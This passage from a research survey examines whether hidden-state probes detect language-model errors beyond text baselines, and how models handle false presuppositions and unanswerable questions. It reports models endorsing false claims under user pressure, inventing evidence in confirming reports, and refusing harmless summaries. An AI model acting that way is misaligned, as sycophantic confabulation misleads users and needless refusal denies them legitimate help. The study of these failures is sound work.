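| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | No | Not available | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

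The text baseline has an advantage over a probe because it is given the reference answer. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that a detector could succeed there by comparing texts, but not that every detector does, and SAPLMA evidently doesn't. Better evidence comes from rerunning DRIFT on HaluEval with responses the model wrote freely. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its apparent skill came from how the dataset was built.

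Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT pass their control, which requires a lead of more than 0.05 over the text baseline, on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. The evidence is weak for TruthfulQA, where DRIFT led by only 0.04. SAPLMA averaged 0.71 there over all 12 models and led by more than 0.05 only on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The HaluBench results are more convincing, since SAPLMA scored between 0.79 and 0.94 and led by more than 0.05 on every model except a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Detectors trained without correctness labels did much worse. Two well-known ones, MIND and HaloScope, scored 0.67 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, below the text baseline.

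Even the HaluBench result is somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports the text baseline as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. The table uses 0.77, the more cautious figure.

The paper also describes RAGTruth as unsolved, with every method between 0.43 and 0.57, but its own results include a probe that scored 0.78 by measuring how much hidden states vary across ten sampled responses. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same dataset with ordinary logistic probes on observer models. The most likely reason for the gap is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 400 training responses, each represented by 49,164 numbers for DRIFT, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 responses. The near-chance scores are therefore probably due more to small training sets than to a lack of useful information in hidden states.

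RAGTruth also has a shortcut in its question-answering part, where Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.86 to 0.87 for their probes. Length is useless on the summaries and data descriptions. The team also compared their probes with a much stronger text-only detector, LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the same annotations to mark unsupported passages. It scored 0.864 overall, against 0.894 for their best probe, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.924. Adding hidden states therefore raised a good text classifier's AUROC by 0.06. But the hidden states come from an observer model, so the gain isn't evidence about the model that wrote the response.

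### Separating the date from the knowledge

Kazei built ConfabQA to deal with the problem of dates. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later events. The model probably saw the answers to the obscure questions in training but will often get them wrong, so including them means that a question from before the cutoff is not always one the model answers correctly. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. It got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the later ones.

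Kazei scored each probe against four baselines:

- single words and word pairs from the question, weighted by rarity;
- numerical features of the text, such as its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words;
- the same features plus the subject area;
- all of these plus the category, which tells the classifier how hard the question is supposed to be.

The last baseline is demanding because it uses a human judgment of difficulty that isn't in the question's wording. The table gives accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B for probes on the last prompt token.

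| What the probe predicts | Questions | Always choosing the commoner label | Best baseline | Probe | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
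| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

In the second row, the probe beats always guessing the more common label by 32 points, but it beats the best baseline by only 3. A paper that reported only the first comparison could present it as strong evidence of self-knowledge. The added values for correctness are all smaller than the variation between test splits. When Kazei repeated the all-questions test on balanced samples, the added value was 4.3 points, which may be a weak signal, but on obscure facts alone it was still indistinguishable from zero.

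The probe is better at predicting whether the model will refuse or confabulate. An added value of 7.4 points means the probe sorts about 41 more of the 549 replies correctly. The added value was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The gain on Llama was small partly because the model refused nearly every question about later events that it couldn't answer, so the wording alone predicted 93.6% of the outcomes.

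Kazei has a plausible explanation for the contrast. Refusing is the model's own action, so the hidden state that produces the first word of the reply has to contain the decision. The model doesn't have to represent whether its reply is correct, because that depends on whether the reply matches the world.

However, this explanation also makes the refusal result less impressive. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output step, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe is largely predicting the next word. A simpler method is to let the model write that word and check it, and Kazei's steering experiments include the figures needed to evaluate this. Without steering, all 30 refusals in the sample opened with a typical refusal word such as "As" or "There", and only 3 of the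 30 confabulations did. Checking the first word would therefore have sorted 57 of these 60 replies correctly, or 95%, compared with the probe's 87% on questions about later events. The sample is small, but it suggests that the probe improves on the question's wording without improving on the model's own output.

The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on who grades the answers. With labels from a stricter grader that used web search, the refusal probe's lead over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei doesn't report the correctness probe's lead over the difficulty baseline with these labels, but it would probably be smaller than 9.8 points. Even so, the ConfabQA results don't justify concluding that Qwen3-1.7B has a refusal signal and no correctness signal.

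### A larger signal in Llama 3.2 3B

The picture changes with other questions and another model. Kazei repeated the correctness test on PopQA, a set of questions generated from a database of facts, and on TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The added value in percentage points was:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 | Not tested |
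| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Llama's added value was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA after Kazei removed the refusals and retrained. Refusals had counted as wrong, and Llama refused 63% of PopQA questions, against under 2% for Qwen3-1.7B, so its probe could have been detecting refusals again. The result after retraining is the best evidence in the study that, before the answer begins, a small model's hidden state can contain information about a coming error that the tested features of the question don't supply.

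Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. To refuse questions it can't answer, a model needs some internal way to distinguish them from those it can, which a model that always attempts an answer doesn't need. The Qwen3-4B result is evidence against size as the explanation, because that model is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but has a much smaller signal. But Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet trained the same model with and without the refusal step.

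Llama's signal also appears to transfer better. Kazei trained a correctness probe on each of the three question sets and tested it on the other two without retraining. Llama's probes beat always choosing the more common label by an average of 18.9 points on the set they were trained on and 15.2 points on the other sets. Gemma 2 2B's average fell from 13.1 points above this baseline to 7.0 below it, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 8.7 above to 1.2 below.

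I say "appears" for Llama because these figures compare the probe with always guessing the more common label, not with the four baselines.

Refusals could also explain part of the transfer. On ConfabQA, Llama answered 240 questions correctly and refused about 500 of the other 544. A detector that recognised every refusal and labelled every other answer correct would be about 94% accurate, and the probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8% there. Kazei removed refusals when testing within PopQA and TriviaQA, but not when testing transfer, so it is still unclear how well the rest of Llama's signal transfers.

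### Adding hidden states to everything else

Once the model has replied, a detector can use other easily obtained information besides the question's wording, including the reply's text, the probabilities of its tokens, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. The average token probability alone does not predict errors well. In ConfabQA, it was about 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. On Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of at most 0.56 from the average on any dataset. A classifier trained on several statistics of the token probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, did better, with AUROCs of 0.87 on HaluEval and MedHallu and 0.76 on HaluBench.

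Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined all these sources before asking what hidden states add. Their baseline has five parts: the answer's identity, its surface form, its text, the token scores and agreement across repeated samples, and the prompt. A logistic classifier scores each part and another combines the scores. They then give the combining classifier one more input, the score of a hidden-state probe, and measure

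Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden state) − AUROC(baseline)

This is a better test than subtracting one classifier's score from another's, because a probe can perform worse than the baseline and still add information the baseline lacks.

The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and has to recall its catalogue number. A reply counts as wrong if it contains a catalogue number that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice. The table gives the AUROC for each task. The multiple-choice baseline includes the model's full reply.

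| Model | Task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

On the open-ended task, the probe adds at most 0.004 to the baseline's AUROC, although its own AUROC is above 0.91 on both models. Changing what the probe reads raised Qwen's gain to only 0.0043. The baseline leaves little room for improvement, because the catalogue number alone gives an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen. The same invented numbers often appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier may be able to memorise them. When Li and colleagues split the data so that the catalogue numbers in the test set were new, Qwen's baseline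 fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.029, though this split also changed the labels somewhat.

The raw gains therefore exaggerate the difference between the tasks. Adding hidden states reduces the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order (one minus the AUROC) by about 14% of its baseline value on the open-ended task and 16% to 17% on multiple choice.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Without token scores and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline drops to 0.57 and the gain from hidden states rises to 0.257, but the final detector is worse than with those features included, at 0.825. A paper that used this weaker baseline could therefore report a gain about nine times as large.

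Li and colleagues read the hidden state at the answer itself. Hidden states before the answer may be less informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions. Probes on the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from a calibrated measure of the model's confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests that a model may evaluate an answer once it has written it, which can shift its internal preferences towards a different one. Hidden states after the answer may therefore be more informative.

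### Whether a small gain is worth having

Even a small average gain may justify using a probe, because it adds very little computation. The model already computes its hidden states, and a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of them. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among sampled replies, needs ten more replies per question. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.56, while the probe SAPLMA scored 0.75. On multiple choice, the probe alone slightly outperformed Li and colleagues' whole baseline, which uses five extra samples per question. When repeated sampling would take too much computation, a probe can be a good substitute, even if it would add little to the results of sampling.

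The argument for using probes to give a warning before the model answers is weaker than it sounds, because most of the good results in this section come from probes that read a finished answer. A classifier that reads only the question can also give an early warning, takes even less compute, and works with closed models, so an early probe should be judged by its margin over that classifier. For correctness on PopQA and TriviaQA, the margin was between 4 and 10 points with Qwen3-1.7B and more than 20 with Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei's models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to larger ones, and anyone planning to use an early probe would have to measure the margin on their own model.

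Even if the probe's average benefit is small, it could still help a lot on the questions where wording helps least. ConfabQA's obscure facts are a natural test because they are all supposed to be hard and all predate the cutoff. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe did slightly worse on them than the best baseline. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei found an added value of 12.3 points in balanced samples, but Llama got only 38 of these questions wrong, and a test that accounted for the choice of questions couldn't rule out an added value of zero.

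## How often models accept or correct a false presupposition

The probes described so far mostly predict wrong answers to questions that have a right answer. A question with a false presupposition needs a correction instead. Models correct the presupposition from 2% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the test. The rate varies with the model, the plausibility of the falsehood, and the instructions in the prompt.

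### False presuppositions in real questions

CREPE, the set of Reddit questions introduced earlier, gives an idea of how often people ask questions with false presuppositions. Yu and colleagues wanted questions from people who were looking for information, because they expected these to differ from questions written to contain a falsehood. They kept posts with enough upvotes and gave two annotators each question and its most upvoted comment. The annotators discarded questions that were subjective or relied too much on personal experience, then judged whether the comment exposed a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote the presupposition and a correction. A third annotator settled disagreements.

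For example, one user asked why today's technology can't reproduce Roman concrete or Damascus steel. The top commenter replied that the technology is good enough but the recipes are lost. The annotators therefore recorded the false presupposition that a lack of technology prevents us from reproducing them.

This method saved the annotators from researching every topic, but it makes each label depend on a single comment. If the comment answers the question and ignores its false assumption, the question is labeled as having no false presupposition. The share of questions with false presuppositions also depends on the definition. Yu and colleagues found 26%, while another team found 10% on the same forum because it left out questions that the comment only partly rejected. In a well-known, heavily filtered set of Google searches, the share was under 5%.

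In a sample of 50 false presuppositions, the most common type (30%) was a false description of what something does, such as the claim that power plants store current. False properties and false causal links made up 22% each, and only 6% involved something that doesn't exist. Tests built on non-existent things, like the question about East Germany's chancellor, therefore cover a type of error that seems to be rare in practice.

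The systems that Yu and colleagues tested in 2022 were moderately good at finding presuppositions but poor at judging whether they were true, largely because they couldn't retrieve the right evidence. We can't infer much about current models from these results, but the questions they used are still useful, and later studies have trained probes on them.

### Five levels of presupposition

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how replies change as the user sounds more convinced. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, most of them clearly true or false, and turned each into five prompts. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, when it is to the west. The examples below are shortened.

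| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0. Neutral | Can you verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile? |
| 1. Mild | It has come to my attention that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Can you tell me more? |
| 2. Unequivocal | It is widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Can you give further evidence? |
| 3. Writing request | Credible sources say the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Could you help me write an article confirming this? |
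| 4. Writing demand | Compile a comprehensive report confirming that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. |

A judge model then labelled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, or neutral. Its labels matched human labels well, with an F1 of 0.93 on 397 replies. The next table gives the percentage of false claims that each model disputed with reasoning on, where the model writes out intermediate steps before replying. The last column gives the percentage for the strongest level with reasoning off, or at its minimum for GPT-5 Mini.

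| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 29.6 | 15.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |
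| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 58.8 | 45.3 |

Even with reasoning, the models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged at level 4. The prompt's wording explains only part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to dispute 16% of false claims when the question was neutral and 41% at level 4, so the stronger wording added about 25 percentage points. Because neutral replies also count as failures, the models endorsed somewhat fewer claims than they left unchallenged.

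The two highest levels also change the task. A model asked for a report confirming a claim may write a one-sided report to follow the request, without accepting the claim. At the first three levels, the user only asks for information, and the range falls less, from 79–85% to 63–76%. This smaller drop is a better estimate of what happens when someone asks a question based on a mistaken belief.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy on true and false claims by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the effect on false claims varied widely. Reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen 3 8B disputed false claims at level 4 by 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 6.7 points in overall accuracy, mostly by agreeing with more true claims. The rate at which it disputed false claims, averaged over the five levels, rose only from 71.6% to 73.2%.

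Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but supported the claim anyway. In 43%, it misrepresented facts or selected evidence that suited the claim. About 12% contained wholly invented evidence, nearly all in response to the two kinds of writing prompt. The models also gave fewer neutral replies when they used reasoning, so their wrong replies tended to be more definite.

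### How plausible the falsehood is

Sieker and colleagues asked models about invented events at German party conferences, varying the wording and the content separately. Their 1,104 prompts used 23 presupposition triggers in plain questions, negated questions and questions with a word like "possibly". In half the prompts a politician did something likely at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech, and in the other half something unlikely, such as singing karaoke. GPT-4o rejected the presupposition in 84% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%.

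A presupposition's content had a clearer effect on rejection than its trigger. GPT-4o rejected 94% of presuppositions about unlikely events and 74% of those about likely ones. It rejected 91% when the parties were the Left and the far-right AfD, and 70% when they were the Left and the Social Democrats, who are much closer politically. Rejection also varied by trigger, from 74% for possessives to 90% for change-of-state verbs, but trigger type had no statistically significant effect of its own. With possessives, GPT-4o gave vague answers more often but did not accept the falsehood more often. Sentence form mattered only for Llama-3-8B, which rejected 21% of presuppositions in plain questions and 9% in questions with "possibly".

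*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, a parallel study by the same researchers (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), tested more plausible falsehoods about the positions that four German parties had given to a voting-advice website. One question asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats want to replace the euro with a German currency, which is not their position. GPT-4o rejected only 38% of these presuppositions and accepted 41%, and its other replies were too vague to classify. A likely reason the rejection rate is so far below 84% is that a wrong policy position sounds more believable than a politician singing karaoke at a rival's conference. The verbs don't explain the gap, because GPT-4o rejected 82% of the conference presuppositions that used verbs of the same kind.

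Models may also accept a false presupposition because they don't know it is false. To check this, Lachenmaier and colleagues asked about each position directly, three times in a form where the right answer was yes and three times in a form where it was no. GPT-4o answered 77% of these direct questions correctly. Even on positions where it got all six right, it rejected the false presupposition on all three attempts only 53% of the time. So GPT-4o often had the information but didn't use it to correct the question. Lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for Llama-3-8B, which got 51% of the direct questions right, about what guessing would give.

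Because the annotators also counted "I don't know" as a rejection, these rates overstate how often the models actually corrected the premise.

### What the question asks for

A falsehood may also be easier to miss when the question is about something else. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested this on Minerva-7B, an open-weight model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they presented a matching falsehood to the model in five ways. In the presupposed version, the falsehood was part of the question, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four versions each asked for the truth after presenting the falsehood as a claim from an invented source, a common opinion, a premise or a leading question.

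| How the prompt put the falsehood | Errors on 25 facts |
|---|---|
| Presupposed | 18 |
| Common opinion | 4 |
| Invented source | 3 |
| Stated premise | 3 |
| Leading question | 1 |

Minerva-7B correctly answered questions about most of the same facts in the other versions, so lack of knowledge can't explain 18 errors. Later experiments, described below, examine the model's internals to find the cause.

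However, the presupposed prompts differ from the other versions in more than how they express the falsehood. Nineteen of the 25 ask for something other than the fact at issue, although Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical in all five versions. For example, one asks for London's population, while its other versions ask for the capital of France. A model can give London's population without mentioning Paris, and a check that looks for the right name in the reply would count this as an error. The experiment therefore shows that Minerva-7B usually gives the correct fact when asked for it and often leaves it out otherwise. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from presupposing the falsehood instead of stating it.

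For a user, the distinction may not matter much, because people who take something for granted don't usually ask whether it is true.

### Refusing sound questions

A model could avoid accepting any false presupposition by refusing every question, so a correction rate means little without the rate at which the model refuses or disputes questions that have nothing wrong with them.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave 110 questions with false premises and 150 answerable controls to the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. The model confabulated on 69.1% of the false-premise questions and handled the other 31% properly, while refusing only one of the controls (0.7%). The difference between the two groups shows that the model can recognize some false premises, but that its main problem is answering too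 readily.

How to weigh the two errors depends on how common false presuppositions are. Suppose an app receives 1,000 questions, and 26% have false presuppositions, as in CREPE. At the measured rates, the Apple model would confabulate on about 180 of them and refuse 5 sound questions. A more cautious model that caught 90% of the false presuppositions but refused 20% of the sound questions would confabulate on 26 and refuse 148 sound ones. If only 5% of the questions had false presuppositions, the cautious model would confabulate on about 30 fewer questions than the Apple model but refuse more than 180 additional sound ones.

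The controls also have to cover the tasks people use the model for. The Apple model hardly ever refused the 150 control questions, but when Pandey and colleagues asked it to summarise 310 harmless texts, it refused 18.4% of them. A more permissive setting provided by Apple made no difference.

Three other small models confabulated far less on the false-premise questions: Gemma 3 4B on 26%, Llama 3.2 3B on 13% and Ministral 3B on 7%. They refused none of the summaries, but the main comparison doesn't report how often they refused the control questions, so their lower rates could partly reflect general caution. The grading detects refusals and corrections by matching set phrases, so it can count an unusually worded correction as a confabulation. It also scores "I don't know" the same as a proper correction.

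Some of the earlier results look different when models are also tested on true claims. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B disputed 12.5 percentage points more of the false claims in the study of presupposition levels, but it also agreed with 7 points fewer of the true ones. Some of its improvement therefore came from a greater tendency to disagree. Neither of the German studies analysed questions with true presuppositions. GPT-4o was especially ready to reject false claims about the AfD, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the party's position, so it might reject true claims about the party too.

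### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. The widest comparison of newer models is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2, which has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, a site that ranks language models, has published the results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Three judge models graded each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. The table gives the percentage of replies graded as clear pushback.

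| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 |

Larger models tend to do better, but size can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 and does far worse. Training probably matters more. Anthropic's models improved from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the open-weight models in studies of model internals are smaller than Gemma 3 27B and belong to older families, so those studies may mainly explain why models fail to object and be less useful for understanding models that usually do.

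Reasoning didn't reliably help on these nonsense questions, and in several model families it made pushback less common. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it gets. Sathyanathan and colleagues did find gains from reasoning, but their false claims contradict known facts, which a model may recall as it works through the question, while a nonsense question may not contradict any single fact.

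The scores have two weaknesses. First, the published account describes no sound questions for comparison, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Second, only declining to engage counts as clear pushback. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, an analysis of 8,000 responses, objects that a model can point out the nonsense, then offer something useful, and get no more credit than a model that noticed nothing. That criticism is right about the headline percentage but not quite right about the three grades, because such a reply can count as partial recognition. The same analysis found that the Claude judge did not favour Claude's answers.

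In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80% for honesty on questions with false premises and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. These models now have successors, so current rates may be higher.

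## Separate internal signals for a wrong answer and an unanswerable question

A common way to stop a model from giving bad answers is to compute one confidence score and withhold any answer that scores too low. But wrong answers and unanswerable questions need different responses. If a model gets the name of West Germany's chancellor wrong, a search could supply it, but a user who asks for the name of East Germany's chancellor needs to be told that the country didn't have one. The system can't determine from a low score alone whether to search or correct the user.

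Confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness even when every question has an answer. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal sources of uncertainty and error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice exam questions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. In Llama, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could reduce accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while switching off an error feature usually changed almost nothing.

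The groups are not stable, however. When Patel and colleagues drew the line between confident and uncertain answers less strictly, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that group. The results are decent evidence that uncertainty and error have partly different internal sources, but they don't extend to unanswerable questions, because the exam had none.

### Questions that a passage can't answer

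The first evidence on unanswerable questions came from reading comprehension, where a question is unanswerable if the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). With an ordinary prompt, the models usually tried to answer unanswerable questions, and their F1 for recognising them was between 0.06 and 0.46 on three datasets. A logistic probe on the final-layer state at the first generated token scored between 0.76 and 0.90.

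Much of the models' overconfidence came from the prompt. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the models' own F1 rose to between 0.54 and 0.92, while most of the probes' scores barely changed. The hidden states therefore already contained most of the information about answerability when the models were answering unanswerable questions anyway. The models also used some of this information, since erasing it from Flan-UL2's hidden state lowered the model's F1 on one dataset from 0.50 to 0.31.

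Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes only with probes on the first layer, a weak baseline because a token's vector does not yet contain any information from the passage there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used a better baseline and tested six newer models of 8 to 31 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. In one of its datasets, each question appears twice, once with the paragraph it needs and once with a similar paragraph that lacks the answer. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.48 on this dataset, no better than guessing, and the probes beat it by at least 0.44. Word choice therefore can't explain how the probes detect that a passage lacks the answer.

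Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, represented unanswerability as a single difference-of-means direction in each of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The direction points from answerable to unanswerable questions, so a higher score means the question looks less answerable. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and each formatting token after the question, added each candidate to the model's hidden state, and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the start of "unanswerable". The selected directions came from near the middle of both models.

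The direction did slightly worse than a logistic probe on the dataset it came from, but better at carrying over to other datasets. There, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the logistic probe. One plausible reason is that the correlations a logistic probe uses to cancel noise may change between datasets.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found the same pattern on Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the direction with two trained alternatives: a small network that edits the hidden states and a small set of added weights (LoRA). They also asked the model directly whether the passage contained enough information. The table shows the share of correct judgments across four datasets.

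| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Network that edits hidden states | 0.842 | 0.678 |
| Added weights | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Asking the model | 0.713 (no training) | 0.713 (no training) |

The comparison unfairly favours the direction, because only the direction got a new threshold on each new dataset. Luo and colleagues set that threshold at the median score, which works well only when half the questions are unanswerable, as they were here. In their best results, Lavi and colleagues also used labelled examples to reset the direction's threshold, but they did not reset the logistic probe's. Without that step, the direction beat the probe in only 7 of 12 combinations of datasets on each model. The direction probably transfers better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline results.

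Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on questions without a passage. After they reset the threshold, F1 was 0.71–0.79 on SelfAware and 0.59–0.62 on CREPE, a set of Reddit questions with and without false presuppositions. Wagner used the same datasets to compare answerability with correctness.

### How SelfAware was built

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some have no scientific consensus, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Others are philosophical, depend on personal taste, or concern the future, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. About a tenth are maths problems with too little information. One of these is how long 24 dollars will last someone who spends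 "3 or 5 dollar a week", which a reader could reasonably answer with "eight weeks or about five".

Yin and colleagues took the 2,337 answerable questions, whose answers are on Wikipedia, from three existing datasets. They chose the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions, but trivia questions are still worded quite differently from questions about the meaning of life. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising which kind of source a question came from. Wagner found that a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a question but not their order, had an AUROC of 0.87. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.94 by weighting words by their rarity.

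Seo and colleagues object that SelfAware doesn't measure self-knowledge, because sorting its questions takes reading comprehension instead. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whatever the answerer knows about mountains. They are right about self-knowledge, but a study of answerability should use labels that depend only on the question. SelfAware is a problem for such a study because the label can be guessed from the question's wording.

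### Three states and two scores

Wagner drew 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable SelfAware questions for each of five models, or 120 of each for Qwen2.5-3B. The models answered in a few words, choosing the most probable token at every step. Wagner recorded two measures of output confidence: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. Wagner took the hidden state from the last prompt token.

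Wagner trained a regularised logistic classifier in every case, because comparing a trained probe with a raw confidence score would favour the probe. One pair of classifiers separated correct from wrong answers to answerable questions, and the other separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The table gives the AUROC on held-out questions.

| What the classifier reads → what it predicts | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
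|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence → correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence → answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state → correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state → answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence predicts correctness fairly well but answerability poorly. Hidden states predict answerability almost perfectly, and in the three larger models they also predict correctness well. The correctness scores are imprecise because the models got few answers right. Gemma's 0.82, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.93.

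Wagner calls these classifiers "equal-capacity". They use the same method, but the confidence classifiers take two numbers as input and the hidden-state classifiers take thousands. The comparison shows that these two common measures of confidence don't capture answerability, but other information in the model's output still might.

The averages for Gemma 2 2B show what goes wrong. They are in standard deviations, so zero is roughly the average question.

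| Question and answer | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

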